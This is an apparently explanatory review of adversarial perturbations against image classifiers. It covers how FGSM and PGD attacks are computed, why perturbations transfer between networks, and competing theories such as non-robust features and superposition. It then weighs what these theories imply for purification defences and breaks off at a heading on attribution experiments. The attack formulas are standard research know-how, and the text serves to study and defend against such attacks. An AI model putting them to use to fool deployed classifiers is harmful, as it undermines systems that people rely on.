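# Adversarial perturbations as model-specific signals, and what this means for input purification

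## What an adversarial perturbation is, and how it differs from random noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. An attacker finds it by optimisation, computing which changes to the input push a trained model's output away from the right answer and making those changes up to some limit. The standard example is an image classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes. A person can hardly tell the altered photograph from the original, but the network puts them in different classes. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2014, and other researchers have since produced it in speech recognisers, language models and models that take both images and text.

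Some defences use a purifier, a step that alters every input before it reaches the model and is meant to remove perturbations while keeping the content. Simple purifiers blur or compress the image. A diffusion purifier adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to denoise. How well purifiers can be expected to work depends on what a perturbation is. If it is a delicate signal tuned to one model, almost any processing might spoil it. Purification is less likely to work if the perturbation exploits weaknesses that many models share, or if the attacker can tune it to the purifier as well.

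### Definitions and the two basic attacks

Write x for the input and d for the perturbation, so that the model sees

x′ = x + d.

For an image, x is the list of all pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so x and d are each lists of D = 3,072 numbers. We can picture d as an arrow in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The perturbation succeeds if the class with the highest score at x′ differs from the true class y.

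The perturbation budget, ε, defines how small a perturbation must be. Researchers measure it in two main ways. The l∞ budget limits the change to any single pixel value, and the l2 budget limits the overall length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An l∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. That permits an overall length of up to about 1.7 in a 32 × 32 image and about 12 in a 224 × 224 image, so the two kinds of budget are hard to compare at a glance. Success rates also depend heavily on the budget, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly as ε grows.

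The length of a perturbation only roughly predicts how noticeable it is to a person. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) includes a perturbation of length 1.12 that could make a ship pass for a car at first glance, and a longer one, of length 1.2, that leaves a horse clearly recognizable.

To find d, the attacker uses the loss, L(x, y), a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the true label y. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the input. The gradient ∇L is a list of D slopes, one for each input value, which give the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step:

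x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the l∞ budget could raise it more. Each input value would change the loss by its slope times its own change, so each should move as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. Under an l2 budget, the best step points along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

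Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, repeats the step with a smaller size α and a fresh gradient each time:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

Here Π is a correction that brings the result back within the budget and the valid range of pixel values. The tests in *CCAR* (2026), a paper on classifiers trained with noisy labels, use a typical budget of 8/255 and a typical 20 steps of 2/255. Without the correction, these steps could produce a change five times as large as the budget allows.

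Iteration helps because the gradient changes as the input moves. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Early in the attack, the cosine averaged 0.758 for a model trained at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained at 0.2. On the second model, a single long step would keep following the first gradient even though the gradient's direction soon changes.

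### Source models, target models and what the attacker knows

The attacker computes the perturbation using the source model, then gives the perturbed input to the target model. The two may be the same network. If they are different and the perturbation still works on the target, it transfers.

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients directly, so the source and target are the same model. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, but can estimate a gradient from the target's outputs on many inputs, or compute the perturbation on another model and rely on transfer. When a purifier is added, a purifier-unaware attacker still computes d on the bare model, while an adaptive attacker optimises d against the purifier and model together. Either attacker may have all of the classifier's weights, so the label "white-box" alone does not specify which attack was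 used to test a defence.

People call perturbations "model-specific" in two senses. The term can refer to attribution, meaning that a perturbation carries traces from which an analyst can infer the source model, the kind of model or the attack method. It can also refer to transfer, meaning that a perturbation works on its source model but fails on others. Neither implies the other. A perturbation could be easy to trace to its origin and still fool every classifier in a test, or it could fool only one model and contain no traces an analyst could use.

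### A linear example

A linear model shows most of what is at stake, and the calculation takes only a few lines. Let the model compute a score w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight, and choose between two classes according to whether the score lies above or below a threshold. A perturbation d shifts the score by

w·d = |w| · |d| · cos θ,

where |w| and |d| are the lengths of the weight vector and the perturbation, and θ is the angle between them. For a given length, only the angle matters.

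An attacker with an l2 budget ε points d along w or directly against it, depending on the class. The cosine then has magnitude 1, and the score shifts by ε|w|. This direction is easy to find because the gradient of the score is w at every point.

If d has the same length but a random direction, the squares of its cosines with D mutually perpendicular axes add up to 1. Each square therefore averages 1/D, so the cosine with w is typically about 1/√D in size and the typical shift is ε|w|/√D. With D = 3,072, √D is about 55, so the aligned perturbation produces a shift about 55 times as large as random noise of equal length typically does. Under a per-pixel budget, the ratio is √D if all weights have the same size and about 44 if the weights follow a bell curve.

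Suppose the attacker then tries the same perturbation on a second linear model, whose weights v have the same length as w and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with w. This model's score shifts by 0.1 · ε|v|, a tenth of the effect on the source. Random noise would typically shift it by about 0.018 · ε|v|, so the perturbation is still about 5.5 times as strong as noise. Only about one random direction in 70 million would do as well.

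How specific this perturbation is to the source model is a matter of degree, and depends on what it is compared with and how long it is. If it is just long enough to cross the source model's threshold, a tenth of the effect will usually be too small to cross the second model's. If it is more than ten times that length, and the input lies equally far from both thresholds, it transfers. Transfer experiments are needed to measure how close the cosine between real networks comes to 0.1. A purifier reduces the dot product of d and w by shortening d or turning it away from w.

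### What happens in real networks

Neural networks are not linear, so the factor of √D needs a separate argument for them. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines both robustness to the worst perturbation within a budget and the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. The linear example suggests that a model can do very well on the random measure and very badly on the worst-case one.

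*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyses how adversarial perturbations and random noise relate. It credits the relation for linear classifiers to an earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), and extends it to curved decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the model's answer changes from one class to another. It also covers the intermediate case, where the attacker may search freely but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier, such a subspace typically captures a fraction √(m/D) of the length of w, so the attacker needs a perturbation √(D/m) times longer than the shortest possible one. This factor is √D for a single random direction (m = 1), but only 10 when m is one hundredth of D. An attacker shut out of 99 per cent of the dimensions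 may therefore still succeed, which matters for filters because they block some directions and leave others open.

For curved boundaries, the result requires the boundary to be nearly flat, with a radius of curvature at least 5D/m times the distance from the input to the boundary. At m = D/100, the radius must be at least 500 times that distance. For a single random direction (m = 1) in a 32 × 32 colour image, it must be more than 15,000 times that distance, which is a strict requirement.

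Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction on four networks, two small ones for handwritten digits and 32 × 32 photographs, and two larger ones for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For subspaces with as few as one hundredth of the dimensions, the measured lengths agreed with √(D/m) to within 10 per cent on average. They also built a perturbation from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled many times, that changed a network's answer without visibly changing the image. They did not measure single random directions, for which the support is the theorem, with its demanding condition, and an example image.

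Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, tested single random directions on a large scale. For each image they computed a gradient direction, found the shortest step along it that changed the network's answer, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that length. They counted an image as susceptible to noise if even one of the 2,000 changed the answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, they trained networks to tell two classes apart. The gradient attack succeeded on 90 per cent of test images. Of those images, 0.17 per cent were susceptible to noise up to twice the length of the attack, 2.6 per cent to noise up to five times the length, and 41 per cent to noise up to ten times the length. On ImageNet, where D is about 150,000, the attack succeeded on 94 and 97 per cent of images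 for two standard networks, and noise up to ten times the length succeeded on 2.5 and 1.4 per cent.

They also prove a bound for a flat boundary: if the nearest boundary lies at distance r, a random perturbation of length up to ℓ crosses it with probability at most

½ · (1 − r²/ℓ²)^(D/2).

The probability falls exponentially as the dimension grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ℓ = 10r, so the bound is about one in ten million per try, and 2,000 tries should succeed on at most 0.02 per cent of images. The measured figure was 41 per cent. Random noise is a poor attack, but on real networks it succeeds far more often than a flat boundary at that distance would allow. The experiment probably overestimates the distance, since it searches along only one gradient direction and the nearest boundary may lie elsewhere. In 3,072 dimensions, an overestimate by a factor of two would explain the gap. A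 curved boundary would also help explain it. On ImageNet, a factor of two would not be enough.

In their simplest model, Sutton and colleagues place a flat boundary between two overlapping balls of data. They show that, in high dimensions, a perturbation that pushes one input well past the boundary will almost always push other inputs of the same class across it too, so the perturbation depends on the classifier and hardly at all on the image. They also show that the difference between random noise and an attack depends on a margin, a gap between typical inputs and the boundary. In a variant where the two classes touch, random noise keeps causing errors at a steady rate however high the dimension.

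Sutton and colleagues also conclude that adding random noise to an image after the attack is very unlikely to bring back the right answer. The linear example shows why. Noise contributes only about 1/√D of its length along w, as often in the harmful direction as in the helpful one, and the attacker's d is still there in full. Noise will bring the image back about half the time if d has moved it only just over the boundary, and will seldom matter if d has moved it well past. The region of wrong answers near the image may be tiny, so a small change can undo the attack, but only if it is well chosen. Most of the benefit of a diffusion purifier should therefore come from the denoising step.

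### Between noise and attack

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compares random noise with adversarial attacks, then measures the effect of perturbations between these two extremes. Even hundreds of thousands of random tries per image, up to 700,000, produced far fewer errors than standard attacks at the same perturbation budget, except at large budgets, where the error rates were close.

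For the intermediate cases, he takes the direction v of a successful attack, draws random noise centred κ units along v, and rescales the result to the length of the original perturbation. The result is pure noise at κ = 0 and approaches the attack as κ grows. The expected cosine between this mixture and the attack direction is about κ/√(D + κ²), so his results can be restated in terms of the linear example. The table gives his results for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 2,000 ImageNet images with an l2 budget of 2.

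| Attack | Success of the attack itself | Errors from mixtures at cosine 0.05 | Cosine at which mixtures cause 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.3% | 20.0% | 0.06 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 97.0% | 5.4% | 0.19 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 6.9% | 0.14 |

PGD almost never fails when the attacker uses its exact direction, but it tolerates dilution less well than the cruder FGSM. Rossolini reads this as a sign that strong attacks exploit narrow regions of error, so a high success rate reveals little about the risk from random disturbances. That seems right for random disturbances, but the results are less encouraging for purification. A mixture that keeps only a seventh of its alignment with the PGD direction still causes errors a quarter of the time. The perturbation budget is much larger than most images need to change class, so even a heavily diluted perturbation can succeed.

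The range of directions that cause errors looks even narrower with l∞ budgets. At 8/255, a quarter of the mixtures cause errors only once their cosine with the 20-step PGD perturbation reaches about 0.39. This is partly an effect of the rescaling, because Gaussian noise has a few very large entries, so a mixture with the same largest pixel change as the attack has an l2 norm several times smaller.

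These mixtures were all tested on the network used to create the attack, so they measure tolerance to dilution, not transfer to other networks. An attack can be strong in one and weaker in the other. Rossolini also tested PGN, which is designed to transfer between networks, and found that it tolerated dilution better than PGD but worse than FGSM in this setting.

### Are adversarial examples just ordinary errors?

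Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under noise and under attack are the same phenomenon, although the results so far make them look different. Every classifier makes some mistakes on noisy images, and in high dimensions, they say, even a low rate of these mistakes means that one must lie close to the clean image.

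Their argument starts from the linear case. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. With a flat boundary, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, r is about 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, however, the noise itself has a typical length of σ√D, or 5.54. An error rate of one in a hundred at distance 5.54 thus implies an error more than 20 times closer.

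Ford and colleagues tested this formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They estimated the noise level at which each image reached a 1 per cent error rate, searched for the nearest error with PGD, and found that for most images the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, noise of typical length 31 caused the network to classify an image as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of cases. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. They also applied a theorem that holds whatever the shape of the boundary. For any classifier with error rate μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem covers only images that are already noisy, so the case for clean images rests on the measurements. In one exception, a network for handwritten digits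 that was trained to resist small perturbations became more resistant to them but did no better in noise.

Sutton and colleagues find networks stable under large noise, while Ford and colleagues find that errors under noise account for adversarial examples. Both can be right because they describe the same geometry at different noise levels. With a flat boundary at distance r, noise of length ℓ crosses it with probability of about Φ(−√D · r/ℓ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. In the worked example from Ford and colleagues, the noise is 24 times longer than r, and the formula gives 1 per cent. At ten times r, the largest noise in the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, it gives about one in 70 million.

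The noise of length 5.54 reaches the error region one time in a hundred. Nearly all of its length lies in irrelevant directions, but it is long enough that the small remainder is occasionally sufficient. The perturbation of length 0.23 reaches the region every time because all of its length lies in the relevant direction, which the attacker has to know. Errors under noise show that an error region is nearby, but to find the direction to it, the attacker needs a model's gradient or some substitute for it.

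Studies disagree on whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest error further away on average, though less than training on adversarial examples did. Sutton and colleagues found no significant drop in the share of images open to attack, and a large loss of accuracy. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the nearest error can move somewhat further away while nearly every image remains open to attack. But they lead to opposite advice. Ford and colleagues propose performance in noise as a quick check on any defence. They report that several purifiers that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression and a trained denoiser, also failed to improve performance in Gaussian noise.

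Their formula is not enough to predict transfer. Applied to two models, it gives the distance from an image to each model's nearest error, but not the angle between the shortest paths to those errors. In the linear example, that angle determined how much of the perturbation's effect transferred to the second model.

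## Theories of why models share some weaknesses and not others

Adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, even though the networks start training from different random weights and often have different architectures. One group of theories attributes the shared vulnerable directions to patterns in the training data, and another to the way networks pack information into their layers. There is also good evidence that some vulnerable directions are not shared between models.

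### Features of the data

The best-known theory comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it correlates with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst change to each input that the budget allows. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but small perturbations can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn such features whenever they help.

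Suppose, for example, that each input consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two numbers are equally informative, because the class averages of each lie two standard deviations apart. The best linear classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. It is right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a classifier that uses only the first number. But a typical input, (1, 0.1), lies only 0.2 from its boundary, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary changes almost nothing except the second number. Any linear model that learns this task from enough data will have nearly the same weights, so the perturbation will transfer.

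Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain such features. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, used PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5 to push each training image towards another class, and relabelled the image as that class. For example, they labelled a photograph of a cat with a faint perturbation towards "deer" as a deer, so nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. They then trained new networks from scratch on this set and tested them on ordinary images with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with an l2 budget of 3 on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

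| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary nine-class ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10 or 11 per cent. The bottom row has the lowest accuracies but is the strongest evidence. When the new label is random, the perturbation may also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and a network could learn from those. When every cat is relabelled "deer", the visible content consistently points to the wrong label. A network that relied on it would label ordinary cats as deer and score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the new networks gave the correct label for 43.7 per cent of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2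 per cent. As a control, the team built the same set with a source model they had trained to resist perturbations. Networks trained on that set gave the correct label for 5.8 per cent of images and the shifted label for 65.5 per cent.

The theory predicts that a perturbation will transfer to models that use the same non-robust features as the source. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set and measured their accuracy on ordinary test images. The higher an architecture's accuracy, the more often perturbations from the original ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across five architectures and one source model, and a general similarity between some architectures and the ResNet-50 could also produce it.

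Another objection is that the new networks merely copied the source network through its errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights. They add that if it copies features, that is what the theory claims. A copied feature could only have helped the network recognise real deer in the test if it contained information about them.

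### Faults of a single model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that work on one network and almost never on another. Standard PGD towards a target class lowers the source model's loss for that class. He added a second term, using ten other networks that he had trained on the same data from different random starts. The attack minimises

L(f, x′, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, true class),

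where f is the source and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. It therefore looks for a perturbation that makes the source give the target class while the other ten still answer correctly. Nakkiran then tried the result on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every class to the next one. All the networks in the transfer test were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the budgets were 8/255 (l∞) and 2.5 (l2).

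| Attack | Success on source | Success on new network | Retrained network gives correct label | Retrained network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations hardly ever transfer to other models, but they fool the source model almost as often as ordinary ones do. A network trained on them learns only to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

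A linear model suggests why an attack loses so little of its effect on the source model when it is made specific to that model. Suppose every model's weight vector is the sum of a common part and a private part, and the private parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part. If the cosine between any two models' weight vectors is c, the private part has √(1 − c) times the length of the whole vector. A perturbation along the source's private part has that fraction of the effect on the source that an equally large perturbation along the whole vector would have. It has no effect on any other model, including models the attacker has never seen. At c = 0.5 the fraction is 71 per cent, which will usually be enough because standard perturbation budgets are larger than most attacks need.

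These results prove that both kinds of perturbation exist, but they do not show how much of an ordinary perturbation is specific to one model. PGD clearly finds shared weaknesses too, since its perturbations transferred between half and four fifths of the time. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result, but say they never meant that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features, only that the ones that do would remain after a model's faults were removed. They also added Nakkiran's perturbations to their comparison of learning and transfer, and the new point fitted the trend, because a new network learns nothing from these perturbations and they do not transfer to it.

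Nakkiran gives a second example, in which the data contain no vulnerable pattern to learn. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with pixel values of −1 and +1. Each pixel has noise of up to 0.1, and 10 per cent of the images are mislabelled. A simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. After one pass through the data, the network was still robust. Once it had fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its classification of almost every test image. The weakness came from bending the decision boundary to fit the mislabelled images. He did not test whether two networks that fit the same wrong labels develop the same weakness.

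### Entangled features and training methods

Ilyas and colleagues treat robust and non-robust features separately. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that the two are often entangled, and that a non-robust feature may respond to a small part of a pattern that people also use, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to dogs.

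Networks trained on relabelled sets should have learned mostly non-robust features, so one test for entanglement shows them images that contain only robust ones. Each image starts as an unrelated photograph, which is altered until an adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed images so as to resist them) represents it in nearly the same way as the image it replaces. Networks trained on the shifted labels got 11 to 14 per cent of these images right on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 per cent on nine-class ImageNet. Without entanglement, accuracy should have been below guessing, because the visible content in training always went with a wrong label. Even the CIFAR-10 figures are barely above guessing, so there is some entanglement, though the experiment gives little idea of how much.

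Springer and colleagues expected robust features to be more widely shared across models, which would make slightly robust networks better sources of transferable perturbations. With an l2 budget of 2, targeted perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 mostly failed on other architectures. Success rose steeply when the source was trained to resist perturbations of length about 1/16, then fell again for much more robust sources. Untargeted perturbations, which only have to cause some error, gained much less.

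Their failures with a standard source seem surprising given Nakkiran's 82.5 per cent, which was also for targeted attacks with a similar budget. The most likely reason for the difference is that Nakkiran's networks all had the same architecture. If so, some of what PGD finds is shared by networks with the same architecture but not by image classifiers in general.

The way a network learns seems to matter even more. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that do not. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image alike, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. To build a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels, Li and colleagues altered each photograph slightly until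 a standard classifier represented it like an unrelated image, then gave it that image's label. They trained each kind of model on this set and fitted a linear classifier to the model's learned representations.

Li and colleagues express each result as a fraction of what the same method achieves with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For the worst of the four methods, the fraction was 0.31 with non-robust features and 0.79 with robust ones. By contrast, a supervised network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on a non-robust set of this kind reached 88 per cent accuracy, or 0.92 of the accuracy with ordinary images. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

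It is not clear that this follows. In the non-robust set, the visible content comes from randomly chosen photographs, and only faint changes match the labels. Supervised training uses the labels to pick out those changes. A method without labels cannot do this, so it will mostly learn the visible content, and would do so even if the faint changes were good evidence of the class.

Their transfer experiments avoid this problem because the networks learned from ordinary images. Perturbations transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNet-50s. The separation is incomplete, though. In one test, an attack on the contrastive training objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. When Li and colleagues simplified the objective to moving the image's representation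 as far as possible from its starting point, accuracy fell to 33.2 per cent.

### Superposition

None of this explains how a network turns a faint pattern into a confident wrong answer. One proposal is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks in 2022. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. It can represent more than m features if it lets their directions overlap. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

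aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

Interference from other features tends to be small on natural inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing them so that their interference adds up.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares two tiny models with three classes and a two-dimensional layer. An input is three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest number. Each class also has a direction in the layer, v₁, v₂ or v₃. The layer holds x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and the score for a class is the dot product of this vector with the class's direction. Both models have v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), but v₃ is (0.71, 0.71) in model A and (0.71, −0.71) in model B.

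The input (1, 0, 0.5) belongs to class 1, and both models classify it correctly, scoring class 1 at 1.35 and class 3 at 1.21. Raising the second number from 0 to 0.3 does not change the true class, and the second number is no evidence for class 3. But in model A the directions for classes 2 and 3 are 45 degrees apart, so the change raises the score for class 3 to 1.42 and the model gives the wrong answer. In model B they are 135 degrees apart, so the same change lowers the score for class 3 to 0.99 and moves the model further from that mistake.

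In general, the most efficient l2 perturbation from class j to class k changes input i in proportion to vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ). This depends only on the angles between features, so rotating all the features together doesn't change the perturbation. The theory therefore predicts that perturbations transfer between models whose features lie at similar angles.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on linear networks with up to 90 classes and 30 dimensions. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. Close agreement is expected in a linear network, because the formula there is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. But the agreement was as close when they added a nonlinear step at the output.

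To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together in the training data, then compared networks trained from different random starts. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised this to 33 per cent. When all the classes were linked in a ring, so that neighbours were often active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, superposition was unnecessary and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

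They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. If the theory holds, a perturbation that turns a truck into a car should also raise or lower the scores for other classes, such as horse and ship, in a pattern predicted by the angles between class directions. On CIFAR-10, with l∞ perturbations of 2/255, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in these other scores was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks with no narrow layer, it was 0.14 under light regularisation and 0.79 under heavy regularisation, which compresses what the network represents.

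Interference between classes explains the form of attacks on heavily compressed networks, but not much about attacks on ordinary ones. Removing the compression also did not make the networks much safer. Robust accuracy was 11.5 per cent with two dimensions and 13.8 per cent with ten, when the ten classes no longer had to overlap. Interference in earlier layers may still be important, but it is harder to measure because nobody knows in advance what the features there are. Image classifiers give only indirect evidence about why attacks transfer. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes at similar angles, but this seems to depend on the classes that the networks confuse. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a large pre-trained network that made almost no errors, the arrangement varied from run to run.

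Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks represented more features and were easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

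Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into a long list of features with few active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more easily, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Images perturbed with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did, but images perturbed with FGSM activated only 1.02 times as many. Gorton and Lewis list transfer among the facts that superposition can explain, but their experiments do not test this.

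### Where the theories conflict

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's brittleness to the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on the features it overlaps with. Their three-class example shows how both accounts could be partly right. In model A, the most efficient perturbation from class 1 to class 3 changes the three numbers in the proportions −0.29, +0.71 and +0.29. The first and third changes alter real evidence and would push any model that had learned the task towards class 3. They make up about a quarter of the perturbation's squared length. The change to the second number makes up the rest, and it works only because of how model A arranges its features. In model B, that change has the opposite effect and outweighs the other two, so the whole perturbation moves model B away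 from class 3.

A network trained on relabelled inputs of this kind would learn something true from the first and third numbers and something false from the second. The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary perturbations contain enough real evidence for a network to learn from, but it does not measure how much of each perturbation is real evidence. Nakkiran's attack shows that an attack can succeed with almost no such evidence. Measuring the shares in trained networks requires experiments that split perturbations into shared and private parts.

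In the ring experiment, the data forced every network into the same arrangement, so even the part of a perturbation that relied on interference transferred. Transfer alone therefore does not prove that a perturbation contains real evidence for the wrong class, since models can also share a mistake. The relabelling results are better evidence than transfer rates that perturbations contain features of the data.

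The dispute between Li and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues is narrower than their papers' titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that some useful non-robust features might be learnable only by certain architectures. Extending this idea to features learnable only with certain training methods is a small step. The remaining dispute is whether a pattern that helps only supervised classifiers counts as a feature of the data. Predicting transfer doesn't require resolving this, only knowing that the source and target should have learned in the same way.

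### What a purifier could remove

If perturbations consist of features of the data, a perturbed input can still look natural. This is a problem for a purifier built only from natural images, without reference to the classifier or the attack. In the earlier example with two numbers, the attack moves (1, 0.1) to about (0.98, −0.1). The first number is now typical of one class and the second is typical of the other. Inputs like this are not especially rare in either class, so the purifier cannot determine from natural data alone which number the attacker changed.

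The purifier must also assume that the change was small, and adding noise is one way to use that assumption. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations, by 11 per cent for the first number and by 80 per cent for the second. A denoiser then has to infer the second number mainly from the first, which tends to restore the value that belongs to the correct class. Ilyas and colleagues likewise expect noise to affect non-robust features most. But the second number also carried real information, and the noise lowers the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on clean inputs from 92 to 82 per cent.

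The results of Li and colleagues are mildly encouraging for diffusion purifiers. If diffusion models learn little from the non-robust features of classifiers, the denoiser is less likely to reproduce them. Perturbations also transfer poorly between training methods, so one computed on a supervised classifier should do little to disrupt a diffusion model. Both points are inferences and apply only to attacks that do not account for the purifier. The findings of Springer and colleagues are less encouraging. If fine patterns are parts of real objects, removing them damages the image's content, and perturbations from slightly robust source models may be both the most transferable and the hardest to separate from the image.

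Perturbations that exploit weaknesses specific to one model look easier to remove than those that exploit shared weaknesses. Nakkiran suggests that the gradient has one component that points towards natural images of the target class and another, more random one that points away from natural images. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to move away from natural images too, because natural images seldom activate features in the combinations that an attacker needs. If so, a denoiser that makes the image natural again should remove the perturbation, whichever classifier it was computed on. Gorton and Lewis found a sharp increase in active features under PGD, which is consistent with this explanation, but none of these researchers tested a purifier.

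The black and white images show that perturbations can look natural even when they exploit weaknesses that other models don't share. Natural noise in these images reaches 0.1 per pixel and the attack changes each pixel by only 0.01, so about 95 per cent of the pixel values stay within the normal range. A purifier that only checked whether the image looked natural would leave most of the perturbation in place. It would do better to replace the fine detail with new detail drawn at random, because the classifier is accurate on images with ordinary noise and fails only when an attacker has chosen the noise.

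## Attribution experiments: reading the source model from the perturbation

Attribution experiments test whether a classifier can identify the origin of a perturbation. Researchers attack many images, label each result with the model or method that produced it, and train an attribution network to predict that label for new images. If the network does better than guessing, the perturbations contain some information about their origin. High accuracy alone does not show what that information is, because the source model, attack method and image class can all affect the perturbation.

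### Telling attacks and architectures apart

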